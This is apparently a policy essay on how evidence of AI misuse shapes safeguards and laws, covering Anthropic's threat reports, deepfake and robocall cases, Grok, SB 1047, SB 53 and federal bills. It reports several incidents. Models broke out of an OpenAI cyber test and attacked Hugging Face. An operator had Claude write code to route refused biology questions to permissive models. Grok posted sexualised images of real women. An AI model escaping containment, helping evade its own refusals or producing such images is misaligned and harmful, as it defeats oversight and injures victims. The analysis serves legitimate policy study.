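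Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but said outsiders did not know which tasks AI had sped up and which ones standard tools could have done. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was harsher. According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, he told Senator Chris Murphy, who had responded to the incident with alarm, that the senator was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies.

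A possible motive does not show that the account is false, and Anthropic admitted that most of the attacks failed and that Claude made things up. The evidence was enough for Anthropic to ban the hackers from its own service, since a company needs little proof to do that. It would be much weaker support for a law, because legislators could not check how much Claude had contributed to the attacks.

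### The September 2026 threat report

Ten months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The operations fell into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, which here means secretly copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. This time Anthropic published indicators of compromise for some cases.

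Anthropic found that criminals and lone activists had adopted the methods of the 2025 espionage campaign. One criminal group broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. Apart from one distillation case, none of the published cases involved Fable or Mythos models. The safeguards on those models may have worked, but few organisations had Mythos, and Fable 5 had been available for only about two months of the period, partly because of its suspension in June.

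The biological cases attracted the most attention. Anthropic said that, to its knowledge, no private company had publicly shared such evidence about its own platform before. It withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries, and said it was not claiming that the scientists intended harm.

| Research | What Claude contributed | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Altering the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes spread, in ways that could make it more harmful | Later editing of research documents | Blocked the original grant application |
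| Studying how bird flu adapts to mammals | Planning, data analysis and editing over several weeks | Confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models |
| Studying how poxviruses evade the immune system | A complete grant application in about an hour | Allowed it, partly because the project aimed to weaken a virus |
| Cataloguing animal venoms for new medicines | Help with the catalogue and with software for designing variants | Allowed most of it |
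| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Design work and deliberately vague progress reports | Allowed most of it |

The classifiers let most of the toxin work through by design, because Anthropic built them to keep novices from making known weapons of catastrophic potential. The people in these cases were working scientists, several with access to well-equipped laboratories. The cases therefore provide little evidence about novices, who were the main reason for ASL-3. They are more relevant to whether models should help trained researchers with work that could serve either medicine or weapons.

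Anthropic banned the accounts and used the findings to improve its safeguards. It banned the accounts in both toxin cases for using Claude from countries where it does not offer service. That rule is easy to apply because the company does not have to judge a scientist's intent. Anthropic also concluded that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities was through programmes for vetted users, and that providers needed to retain some data to notice misuse.

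Anthropic had found several of these cases in May, before it launched Fable 5, but it based that model's broader biological restrictions mainly on test results. All five cases fall within virology and toxicology, the fields that Anthropic kept restricted when it loosened the rules in August.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it called adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, so a link to such an institution is evidently a weak sign of danger by itself. Some had notable potential for both good and harm, but Anthropic did not say how many.

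### Weapons work or ordinary science

Andrew Weber, who oversaw nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes at the Pentagon under President Obama, read the biological cases before publication. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Weber called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Weber wanted only trusted researchers to have access to models this capable in biology. Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, also saw the findings early and thought they supported fears that bad actors were secretly using AI to improve their chances of making dangerous pathogens.

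*Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) quotes Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, who thought it would be a leap to treat the cases as evidence of a secret weapons programme. He said the pathogens all cause disease naturally somewhere in the world, so there are good reasons to study them. He added that a military institute may also be trying to protect its own soldiers, as the US military does when it pays for research on infectious diseases. To judge whether a project belonged to a weapons programme, he would want to know the researcher's publication record, the institution's affiliations, who paid for the work, and whether other evidence pointed to an active programme in that country.

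The scientists' efforts to hide are also ambiguous. They used foreign servers, resellers and throwaway accounts, perhaps to keep the research secret, but a scientist in a blocked country has to take similar steps to use Claude at all, even for harmless work. An anonymous expert told Gounder that the cases were consistent with legitimate researchers seeking the help that American and European colleagues already get.

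Koblentz's reading fits the published evidence better than Weber's. Klein said Anthropic did not know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon, though he found such work at a military institution concerning. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) also quotes Anthropic's caution that the cases are not evidence of imminent biological threats. Weber may have drawn on knowledge of state programmes from his years in government, but the five cases alone do not establish his conclusion.

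His proposal is easier to defend than his interpretation, because a company that cannot tell a vaccine researcher from a weapons developer has a reason to vet both. But if most of these scientists are doing ordinary research, vetting that excludes them will slow useful work on diseases that are common where they live.

Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, was more concerned that the decisions had been left to Anthropic. He credited the company for catching the attempts and publishing them, but stressed that it had done both voluntarily. No US policy required developers to assess their models for biological risks of this kind. Representative Greg Casar made a similar complaint, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams, and called on Congress to ban catastrophic uses of AI such as making biological weapons. Making biological weapons is already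 a federal crime, so a ban on using AI for it would add little unless it also imposed duties on developers. Inglesby's point is a more direct argument for such duties, and it holds even if none of the five projects was sinister.

### What a developer's records leave out

Intent is hard to judge from a conversation, partly because the most dangerous users have the most reason to disguise it. Anthropic regards open talk of causing harm as a sign that someone is not very sophisticated. It also points out that scientists may not know the purpose of their own work. The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

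The records also do not show how many cases the company missed. Finding five worrying projects would imply a total of about ten if Anthropic's methods catch half of them, but about 500 if they catch one in a hundred. Nobody knows the detection rate, and the five published cases are only examples that Anthropic chose from a larger number.

Some blind spots are known. The platform behind the chikungunya application used a service that does not retain conversations. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on traffic from the platforms it used to collect human feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access without these classifiers and produced around 133 million exchanges. This was a large gap in a safeguard that Anthropic had presented as central,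 though it is not evidence that any of them misused the access.

Careful attackers may not appear in any company's records. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use a closely watched American model for espionage when it could use a private one. She suggested the hackers may have wanted the publicity. Hackers who avoid closely watched models could be more common than those who use them, and Anthropic would not see them.

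Records also don't show what users could have done without the model. Anthropic tries to judge uplift by how much AI increased the speed, scale and depth of an operation, but it observes only the people who had Claude. It estimated that the bird flu researcher received mostly clerical help, which seems plausible given that the help came from two of its weaker models. In the poxvirus case, an hour is remarkably fast for a whole grant application, but the customer may already have had the main idea, and much work would remain between the application and a finished experiment. A controlled trial with trained virologists could measure how much time the model saves, but not whether such people would misuse it.

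A company usually can't see what people do after it blocks or bans them, but the chikungunya case is a partial exception. Anthropic banned the platform's accounts in May, but the operator returned within days and then changed the software so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change, because the operator described it as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals. Gounder notes that Anthropic did not say which other model received the questions or whether it answered them. If it answered them well, blocking Claude mainly delayed the researchers.

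A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, and a test firing of one rocket appears to have failed. Anthropic banned the group, but the group had already built simulation tools that did not depend on Claude.

Other companies' records could fill some of these gaps, especially if an outside body could compare them. Each company currently decides what to disclose. Anthropic says in *Threat Intelligence* that it shares what it learns with governments, partners and the public "when relevant". Anthropic has been more open than the law requires, but a company could publish the cases that support the policies it wants and leave out the ones that embarrass it.

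### A cloned voice before an election

People harmed by misuse can report it themselves, so the evidence no longer depends on the developer. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them to save their votes for the November election. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording with AI.

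On 8 February, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone services, ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls. A caller therefore needs the recipient's consent before using one, unless an emergency or exemption applies. The FCC had begun asking about AI and robocalls the previous November, so the New Hampshire calls probably hastened a decision already under way.

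The FCC needed only to decide whether an existing rule covered a new technique, so its ruling did not depend on how much AI had helped the caller. A good impressionist could have recorded the same message, and nobody established how many people stayed at home because of it. The FCC later fined Kramer $6 million for disguising the number the calls came from, which was illegal whatever voice he used. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in June 2025. Kramer said he had wanted to warn people about AI. If so, the calls were a kind of staged demonstration on voters who had not agreed to take part.

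The restraint applied to callers, and companies could still sell voice cloning. ElevenLabs, whose software reportedly produced the recording, suspended the user responsible.

### Intimate images and the Take It Down Act

Sexual images made without the subject's consent had many more victims, and Congress took much longer to act. In late 2017, a Reddit user began posting pornographic videos with celebrities' faces added by AI. Simple apps later let people do the same to anyone whose photograph they had. In October 2023, a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, used such an app on pictures of her and her friends and shared the results on Snapchat. Some of the images stayed online for about nine months, until the office of Senator Ted Cruz contacted the company.

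Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024, and Berry campaigned for it. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, whether the images are real or made with AI. It also requires websites and apps that host users' posts to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and gave them until May 2026 to set up a removal process.

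Victims gave strong evidence on points where developers' records are weak. They could say who had appeared in the pictures, that they had not consented, and what had happened to them afterwards. The main objections were to the remedy. EFF and other civil-liberties groups warned that people could use false requests to take down lawful material, and that a 48-hour limit would encourage websites to delete material before checking the requests.

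The act punishes people who publish the images and places duties on the services that host them. Like the FCC's ruling, it does not restrict AI developers, so it does not stop a company from offering a model that makes such images.

### Grok and the images posted in public

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, can answer users publicly on the social network X, which xAI also owned. In late December 2025, people began replying to women's photographs and asking Grok to show the women in bikinis or less. Grok often did so and posted the altered picture in the same conversation, where the woman and her followers could see it.

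The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate counted images of people in underwear or swimwear, so many may not have met a legal definition of an intimate image. But even a small fraction of 3 million would be a large number, and tools for making such images had seldom been so easy to use or so public.

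X restricted image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day and Malaysia soon followed. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X on 12 January. Two days later, X said it had stopped Grok's account from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Reuters reporters who tested Grok afterwards could still get sexualised pictures, even after telling it that the subjects had not consented.

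Unlike the two earlier cases, this one led directly to limits on an AI system. Grok itself made the images and posted them, so regulators did not have to ask whether someone could use its answers to cause harm.

### Why victims moved lawmakers sooner

| Case | Harm | Restraint | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned-voice robocall | 21 January 2024 | FCC ruling, 8 February 2024 | 18 days |
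| Intimate images | Late 2017, or October 2023 for the Texas case | Take It Down Act, 19 May 2025 | More than seven years, or 19 months |
| Grok | Late December 2025 | Limits by X and a block in Indonesia, 9 and 10 January 2026 | About two weeks |

The quick responses came from bodies that already had the power they needed. The FCC reinterpreted a law from 1991, and Indonesia's government could already block websites. Britain had passed a law in 2025 that banned creating intimate images without consent, but it did not bring the ban into force until February 2026, soon after the Grok scandal. New legislation took much longer, even with almost no opposition. Women had been complaining about fake sexual images for years before Congress acted, so harm to victims alone does not explain the differences in speed.

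Still, victims can persuade a legislature more easily than trials can. A trial of biological uplift gives lawmakers only an uncertain estimate of how much AI helps with a substitute task, while Berry could describe something that had already happened. It hardly mattered whether AI had made it more likely, because Congress was punishing an act that almost everyone considered wrong.

People also respond more strongly to one identified person than to statistics. In a 2007 experiment by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic, people gave an average of $2.38 to help a named hungry girl in Mali and $1.14 when they read only statistics about hunger in Africa. Nobody can identify the people a filter on biology questions might save. Politicians have a further reason to respond to identifiable victims, because those victims and their parents can vote, testify and appear on television.

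The proposed rules were also easier to accept. Hardly anyone defends publishing fake nude pictures of a schoolgirl, whereas restricting what AI models can answer about biology burdens many legitimate scientists. The early trials by RAND and OpenAI, published in the same month as the New Hampshire calls, gave lawmakers little reason to hurry with such restrictions.

Trials and tests have had more influence on developers, who can add safeguards without a vote, than on legislators. Anthropic, for example, adopted its ASL-3 safeguards when no one was known to have been harmed.

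## Laws and bills built on misuse evidence

Anthropic could decide on its own to put ASL-3 safeguards on a model, using evidence it admitted was incomplete. Legislators have to win votes and specify in advance which harm a law covers and what triggers each duty. Evidence of misuse can help them define the harm, set the triggers, or persuade people that a law is necessary.

So far, legislators have used misuse mainly to define harms, while the duties they have enacted depend mostly on how much computing power a developer used and how much it earns. A plausible threat is enough to justify a definition, because listing biological weapons in a statute restricts nobody by itself. Making a duty depend on a finding of misuse requires much stronger evidence, since someone has to produce the finding in time to act on it and may have to defend it in court.

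### SB 1047 and the veto

California's legislature passed the first major attempt, Senate Bill 1047, in August 2024. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, built it around a list of "critical harms" that a model might cause or materially enable:

- the creation or use of a CBRN weapon in a way that causes mass casualties
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, if the model carries them out or gives precise instructions for them
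- mass casualties or damage on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity

The list excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. This was a simple test of marginal risk, and harm from a model that only repeated a textbook would not have counted.

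California's SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. Their developers would have had to send safety plans to the state's attorney general and be able to turn off models they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so evidence of such a risk would have been grounds for blocking a release.

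Supporters of SB 1047 had little measured evidence that AI models made misuse easier. The trials that RAND and OpenAI published in January 2024 had found no statistically significant benefit from using a model. On 12 September, OpenAI rated o1-preview a medium risk for CBRN weapons because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. Yoshua Bengio said that this made a law like SB 1047 more urgent. The bill's own findings, however, were about what future AI might make possible.

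Opponents of the bill included Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and Meta's chief AI scientist, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Li argued that the bill would punish developers for what other people did with their models and hurt universities and open-source projects.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected to rules "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and what they can do. He also thought the bill could give the public a false sense of security by covering only the largest models, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

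The complaint about settings makes sense for AI that helps decide who gets a loan or a hospital bed, but it makes little sense for misuse, where the feared attacker would be asking an ordinary chatbot for advice. Newsom's complaint about evidence is stronger, though it applies mainly to the ban on risky releases. In 2024, nobody had a reliable method for showing that a model posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties, and a developer could not have known in advance which test results would count as showing one. The lack of such a method was a much weaker reason to reject safety plans, which would have helped to develop it.

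Wiener rejected any suggestion that the bill had no empirical basis. In a California State Senate press release, he pointed out that the companies themselves acknowledged the risks were real and growing rapidly, and that their voluntary promises were unenforceable.

### The expert report

Newsom asked Li and other researchers for the analysis he wanted, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025), appeared the following June. Chayes and colleagues took a broader view of evidence than Newsom seemed to in his veto message. They counted simulations, adversarial testing and lessons from other industries as well as observed harm, and noted that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage.

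The report also said that the evidence had grown since its March draft, particularly on whether models add to CBRN risks. Much of the new evidence came from developers, and Anthropic had adopted ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 only a month before the final report. The report therefore relied partly on the kind of tests that Ho and Berg criticised that year.

Chayes and colleagues recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders check those practices, and that the state protect whistleblowers and collect incident reports. These measures would also help legislators learn whether stricter rules were necessary. The recommendations did not include a ban on dangerous releases.

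### SB 53

Newsom signed Wiener's narrower bill, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It concerns "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do at least one of three things in that incident:

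- provide expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The weapons item closely resembles the thresholds in companies' own policies. As in SB 1047, information that people can already get does not count, provided they can get it from a source other than another large AI model. Marginal risk is hard to measure because it depends on the choice of baseline. This condition sets the baseline, so a company cannot excuse its model by showing that a rival's would give the same advice.

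The cyber item is narrower than it looks because it covers only attacks without meaningful human oversight. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, Claude did most of the work, but people reviewed its findings and approved the attacks. A developer could argue that this was meaningful oversight, so such a campaign would fall outside the definition however much damage it did. The wording fits a model acting by itself better than it fits criminals using one as a tool, although criminal use is the best-documented kind of misuse.

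SB 53's main duties apply without any finding of danger. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Newsom's objection that SB 1047 overlooked smaller models also applies to SB 53, but it is less serious here because an unnecessary report burdens developers far less than an unnecessary ban.

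Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they set and test thresholds for catastrophic risk. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model. The law turns a voluntary if-then commitment into an enforceable one, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. However, each company still chooses its own threshold and may change it, as Anthropic did in 2026, if it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days.

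SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Most kinds of incident count only once they have caused harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer, provided the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. The biological cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report would probably not qualify. The state will therefore receive little of the evidence about attempted misuse that companies now disclose voluntarily.

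### New York and the European Union

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Its original text set the threshold for harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage, caused by either a CBRN weapon or a model committing crimes without meaningful human intervention. Like SB 1047, it barred the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it to be close to SB 53, and the amendments removed the ban. The main remaining difference from SB 53 is that companies have 72 hours to report an incident. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with a law of this kind.

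The European Union's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, defines misuse more in terms of uplift. Its CBRN category covers models that significantly lower the barriers for malicious actors, or significantly increase the harm they could do, at any stage from designing a weapon to using it. Its cyber category applies the same criteria to large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks. The code also covers loss of control and harmful manipulation.

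The code's safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which EU law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Companies that sign it set their own risk levels, test their models against them, possibly with uplift trials, and allow a margin for uncertainty in the results. If the risk is unacceptable, they must reduce it before going ahead, which can mean not releasing the model. The code comes closer than SB 53 to making evidence of misuse trigger restraint, though each company still decides how much risk is acceptable.

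| Law or code | Misuse it covers | What triggers the duties | Evidence used to persuade | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | CBRN weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure | Computing power and cost, with a ban on unreasonably risky releases | Warnings about future models | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53 | Expert-level help with CBRN weapons, and cyberattacks without human oversight | Computing power and revenue | Developers' reports of rising capability | In force |
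| RAISE Act | Largely the same as SB 53 | Largely the same as SB 53 | California's example | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU code | Lower barriers to CBRN and cyber attacks, or greater harm from them | Computing power, then each company's own risk levels | International agreement on which risks matter | Voluntary, and backed by a binding act |

The code is voluntary, but it is the simplest way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Under the act's timetable, the European Commission could start enforcing the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself or act on an alert from a panel of independent scientists, and it can ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act.

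### A model that acted on its own

In the summer of 2026, a different kind of evidence began to drive US legislation. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, announced in July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems. The agent combined OpenAI's GPT with an unreleased model. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes OpenAI as explaining that the attack happened during an internal test of cyber capability, which prompted the models to attempt complex attacks. The models had broken out of the test environment.

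OpenAI's staff had asked the models to attack targets inside a test, and nobody was trying to harm Hugging Face, so this was not misuse by a person. The incident was strong evidence that such models could do damage outside a laboratory, since there was a real victim, but it was no evidence about what criminals would do with them.

On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to require a "kill switch" for the most powerful models. In certain emergencies, including a loss of control, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit a model. A company would face penalties of up to $2 million a day for lacking a working switch and up to $20 million a day for ignoring an order. The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered.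 According to Lieu's office, companies would also have to report incidents and keep forensic records of them.

The switch is poorly suited to this incident. OpenAI was running the models in its own test, so the main difficulty was keeping them inside the test environment and noticing when they left. The government can issue an order only after someone has noticed. OpenAI responded by promising stronger protections around training and testing, which address the cause more directly. Incident reports and forensic records are much more suitable than the switch, because other developers could learn from them how the models got out.

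A better argument for the switch concerns worse future cases. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said that no law guarantees that companies can shut down a system that escapes human control. If they cannot, discovering this during an emergency would be dangerous. But a switch works only on computers the developer controls, so it would not help if a model copied itself elsewhere or someone stole its weights.

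The bill might also have given the government a clearer legal basis for suspending Fable 5 than the export rules it used that June. That depends on what counts as an emergency, which the bill largely leaves to the agency to decide. A jailbreak that lets customers find software flaws is not obviously a loss of control.

### How the case for legislation changed

Several later proposals relied on similar incidents. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders that the summer's "wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and whistleblowers' accounts made binding federal standards necessary. Senator Adam Schiff warned in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) of developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents".

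Newsom also changed course that month, ordering new safety plans that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations, announced in November, would let the state set safety standards, require independent testing, order a shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI. The governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), cited dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped test environments. The recommendations are not law, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

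Misuse remained part of the debate. Senator Ted Cruz, who was negotiating a bill with Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, described its subject as catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the negotiators were considering requiring developers to design against catastrophic risks, and creating a power to block unsafe models that companies could challenge in court. But incidents with models acting alone had an advantage as evidence, because they had already happened and legislators did not have to guess how many people might want to attempt them.

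The danger is that legislators will respond to one kind of incident by voting for powers meant to address another. Better containment of tests would not stop someone from asking a released model for help with a weapon, and a filter on biology questions would not have protected Hugging Face.

### Three federal proposals

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals for regulating the most advanced models. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in who does the testing and how much the government must know before it can act.

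| Proposal | What would let the government stop a model | Who tests the model |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | The Commerce Secretary judges it unacceptably dangerous, or an emergency arises | Government evaluators inside the company |
| MONITOR Act | The developer has not obtained approval to release it | Independent organisations |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | The government judges it dangerous, without binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |

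The FRONTIER Act has the clearest link to misuse. Its July text, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), adopted SB 53's figures of 50 people and $1 billion and defined catastrophic risk partly as a model helping with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons. Its original sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, wanted uniform national rules to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a Democratic co-sponsor of that version, has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new bill.

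The online commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* called the July version "a visibility bill at heart", although that version included an emergency power. The revision is still largely a visibility bill. According to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, the revision adds wider incident reporting, penalties connected with near misses, and guaranteed access for independent testers inside companies. But without binding standards, a company could pass every audit of its own promises and still disagree with the government about whether its model was too dangerous to release.

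The SAFE AI Act would be much stricter. Models would have to meet government standards, and officials would test them before a company used them, even internally. Its sponsors have argued for it mainly by citing incidents in which AI acted autonomously. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models break out of tests and hack other companies. The draft would also let the regulator limit how fast a developer's models gain capability, which addresses loss of control of AI more than misuse.

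Bureau of AI objects that the emergency power depends on a "serious and immediate danger", which is a judgement rather than a measurement. The Fable 5 dispute showed how widely such judgements can differ. Writing a single test score into the law would create a different problem, because knowledge tests saturate quickly and statutes change slowly. A better compromise would be for the law to list the kinds of evidence an order must cite and to require a prompt independent check. Hashim and colleagues' more practical complaint is that the emergency power would start almost immediately, while most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months.

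Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would reverse the burden of proof by requiring approval before release, so officials could keep a model off the market without finding that it was dangerous. In 2025, Anthropic treated uncertainty as a reason to add safeguards, but under the bill such uncertainty could become a reason to withhold a model altogether. Depending on the regulator's criteria, that could prevent a disaster or delay useful models while testers tried to prove something that cannot be proved.

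Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's existing approach. Formalising it would answer part of Conner's objection to informal licensing, though companies would still need a deadline for decisions and a right to appeal.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft, and no proposal has become law. Congress has also been slow with less ambitious bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) noted in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

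### When the definition becomes the trigger

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which would limit the government's power through its definition of harm. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Independent evaluators, whom the companies themselves might pay, would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a risk to the Commerce Department.

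Anthropic's draft takes the numbers from SB 53, where they define the subject that a company must write about. Under the draft, officials would instead have to prove, before acting, that a risk met those numbers and was imminent.

None of the model tests described so far could show that a biological attack was imminent, because none reveals whether anyone is planning one. The earlier example of withholding a model implied a 0.2 percent chance of an attack each year. If the attack would do $10 trillion of damage, somewhat less than Karnofsky's figure for COVID-19, the expected loss would be $20 billion a year. Withholding the model at a cost of $5 billion a year would then be well worth it, yet hardly anyone would call an attack imminent at a 0.2 percent chance. The draft would suit cyberattacks better, because testers can show that a model breaks into realistic systems, and attacks are common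 enough for officials to expect one soon.

Hashim, in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), argued that Anthropic's draft bill was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it even harder to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic had both a reasonable motive and a commercial one for wanting a strict standard after the suspension of Fable 5. Stanciuc, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), reported that a spokesperson said the draft reflected policies the company had advocated since June, but that Anthropic promised to revise it after the criticism.

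## Arguments for and against making restraint wait for evidence

Officials could almost never block a model over biological weapons if they had to prove that an attack was imminent, as Anthropic's draft bill proposed, but without any burden of proof they could keep harmless models off the market for years. Most people in this debate want a standard between these two, but they disagree about how much evidence a restraint needs, who should supply it, and what to do while it is missing.

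### The case for a specific trigger

Holden Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer makes a practical case for if-then commitments. Naming a capability in advance gives testers a definite question to answer, and developers need costly safeguards only for models that have that capability or are close to it. The 2023 pause letter, by contrast, would have paused the training of every system more powerful than GPT-4, whatever it could do.

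Specific claims can also be tested and found wrong. The 2025 laboratory trial, for example, showed that the gains forecasters had expected for novices were very unlikely, but no trial could refute the general claim that AI is advancing too fast.

Karnofsky has since revised part of his argument. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewriting of its policy. His 2026 post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes a "grey zone" in which a company can't make a good case that a risk is low but can't persuade others that it is high. Anthropic entered this zone with Claude Opus 4, and even a well-resourced trial did not settle the question. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to expect a single threshold to come early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough for the evidence to persuade governments.

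If-then commitments also appeal to people who disagree about how soon the danger will arrive. By September 2024, 16 companies had said they would write policies along these lines. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, has proposed a similar structure for AI that automates AI research. If the automated research passed a danger threshold, developers would have incentives to move computing power and staff into new applications or safety research.

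But people can agree on a trigger and still disagree about whether a model has reached it, and developers can change the wording. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of developers' safety policies, found that one developer had changed its response to a high risk from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The practical difference may be small, since both versions called for reducing the risk to a moderate level. A more important change was to the threshold for AI that substantially speeds up AI progress. It once covered a model that "can or has been used" to do this, but the later wording covers only one that "has been used". The developer would therefore have to wait for the effect that the threshold was supposed to warn about.

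The last advantage is that a developer can fit the safeguard to the threat. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models would not have become so resistant to jailbreaks on weapons topics without its policy. The work needed help from many departments with other priorities, and a public goal gave them a reason to cooperate. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. Anthropic could have aimed for weaker protection across more subjects, and it is hard to know which approach would have prevented more harm.

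### How a demand for evidence can delay it

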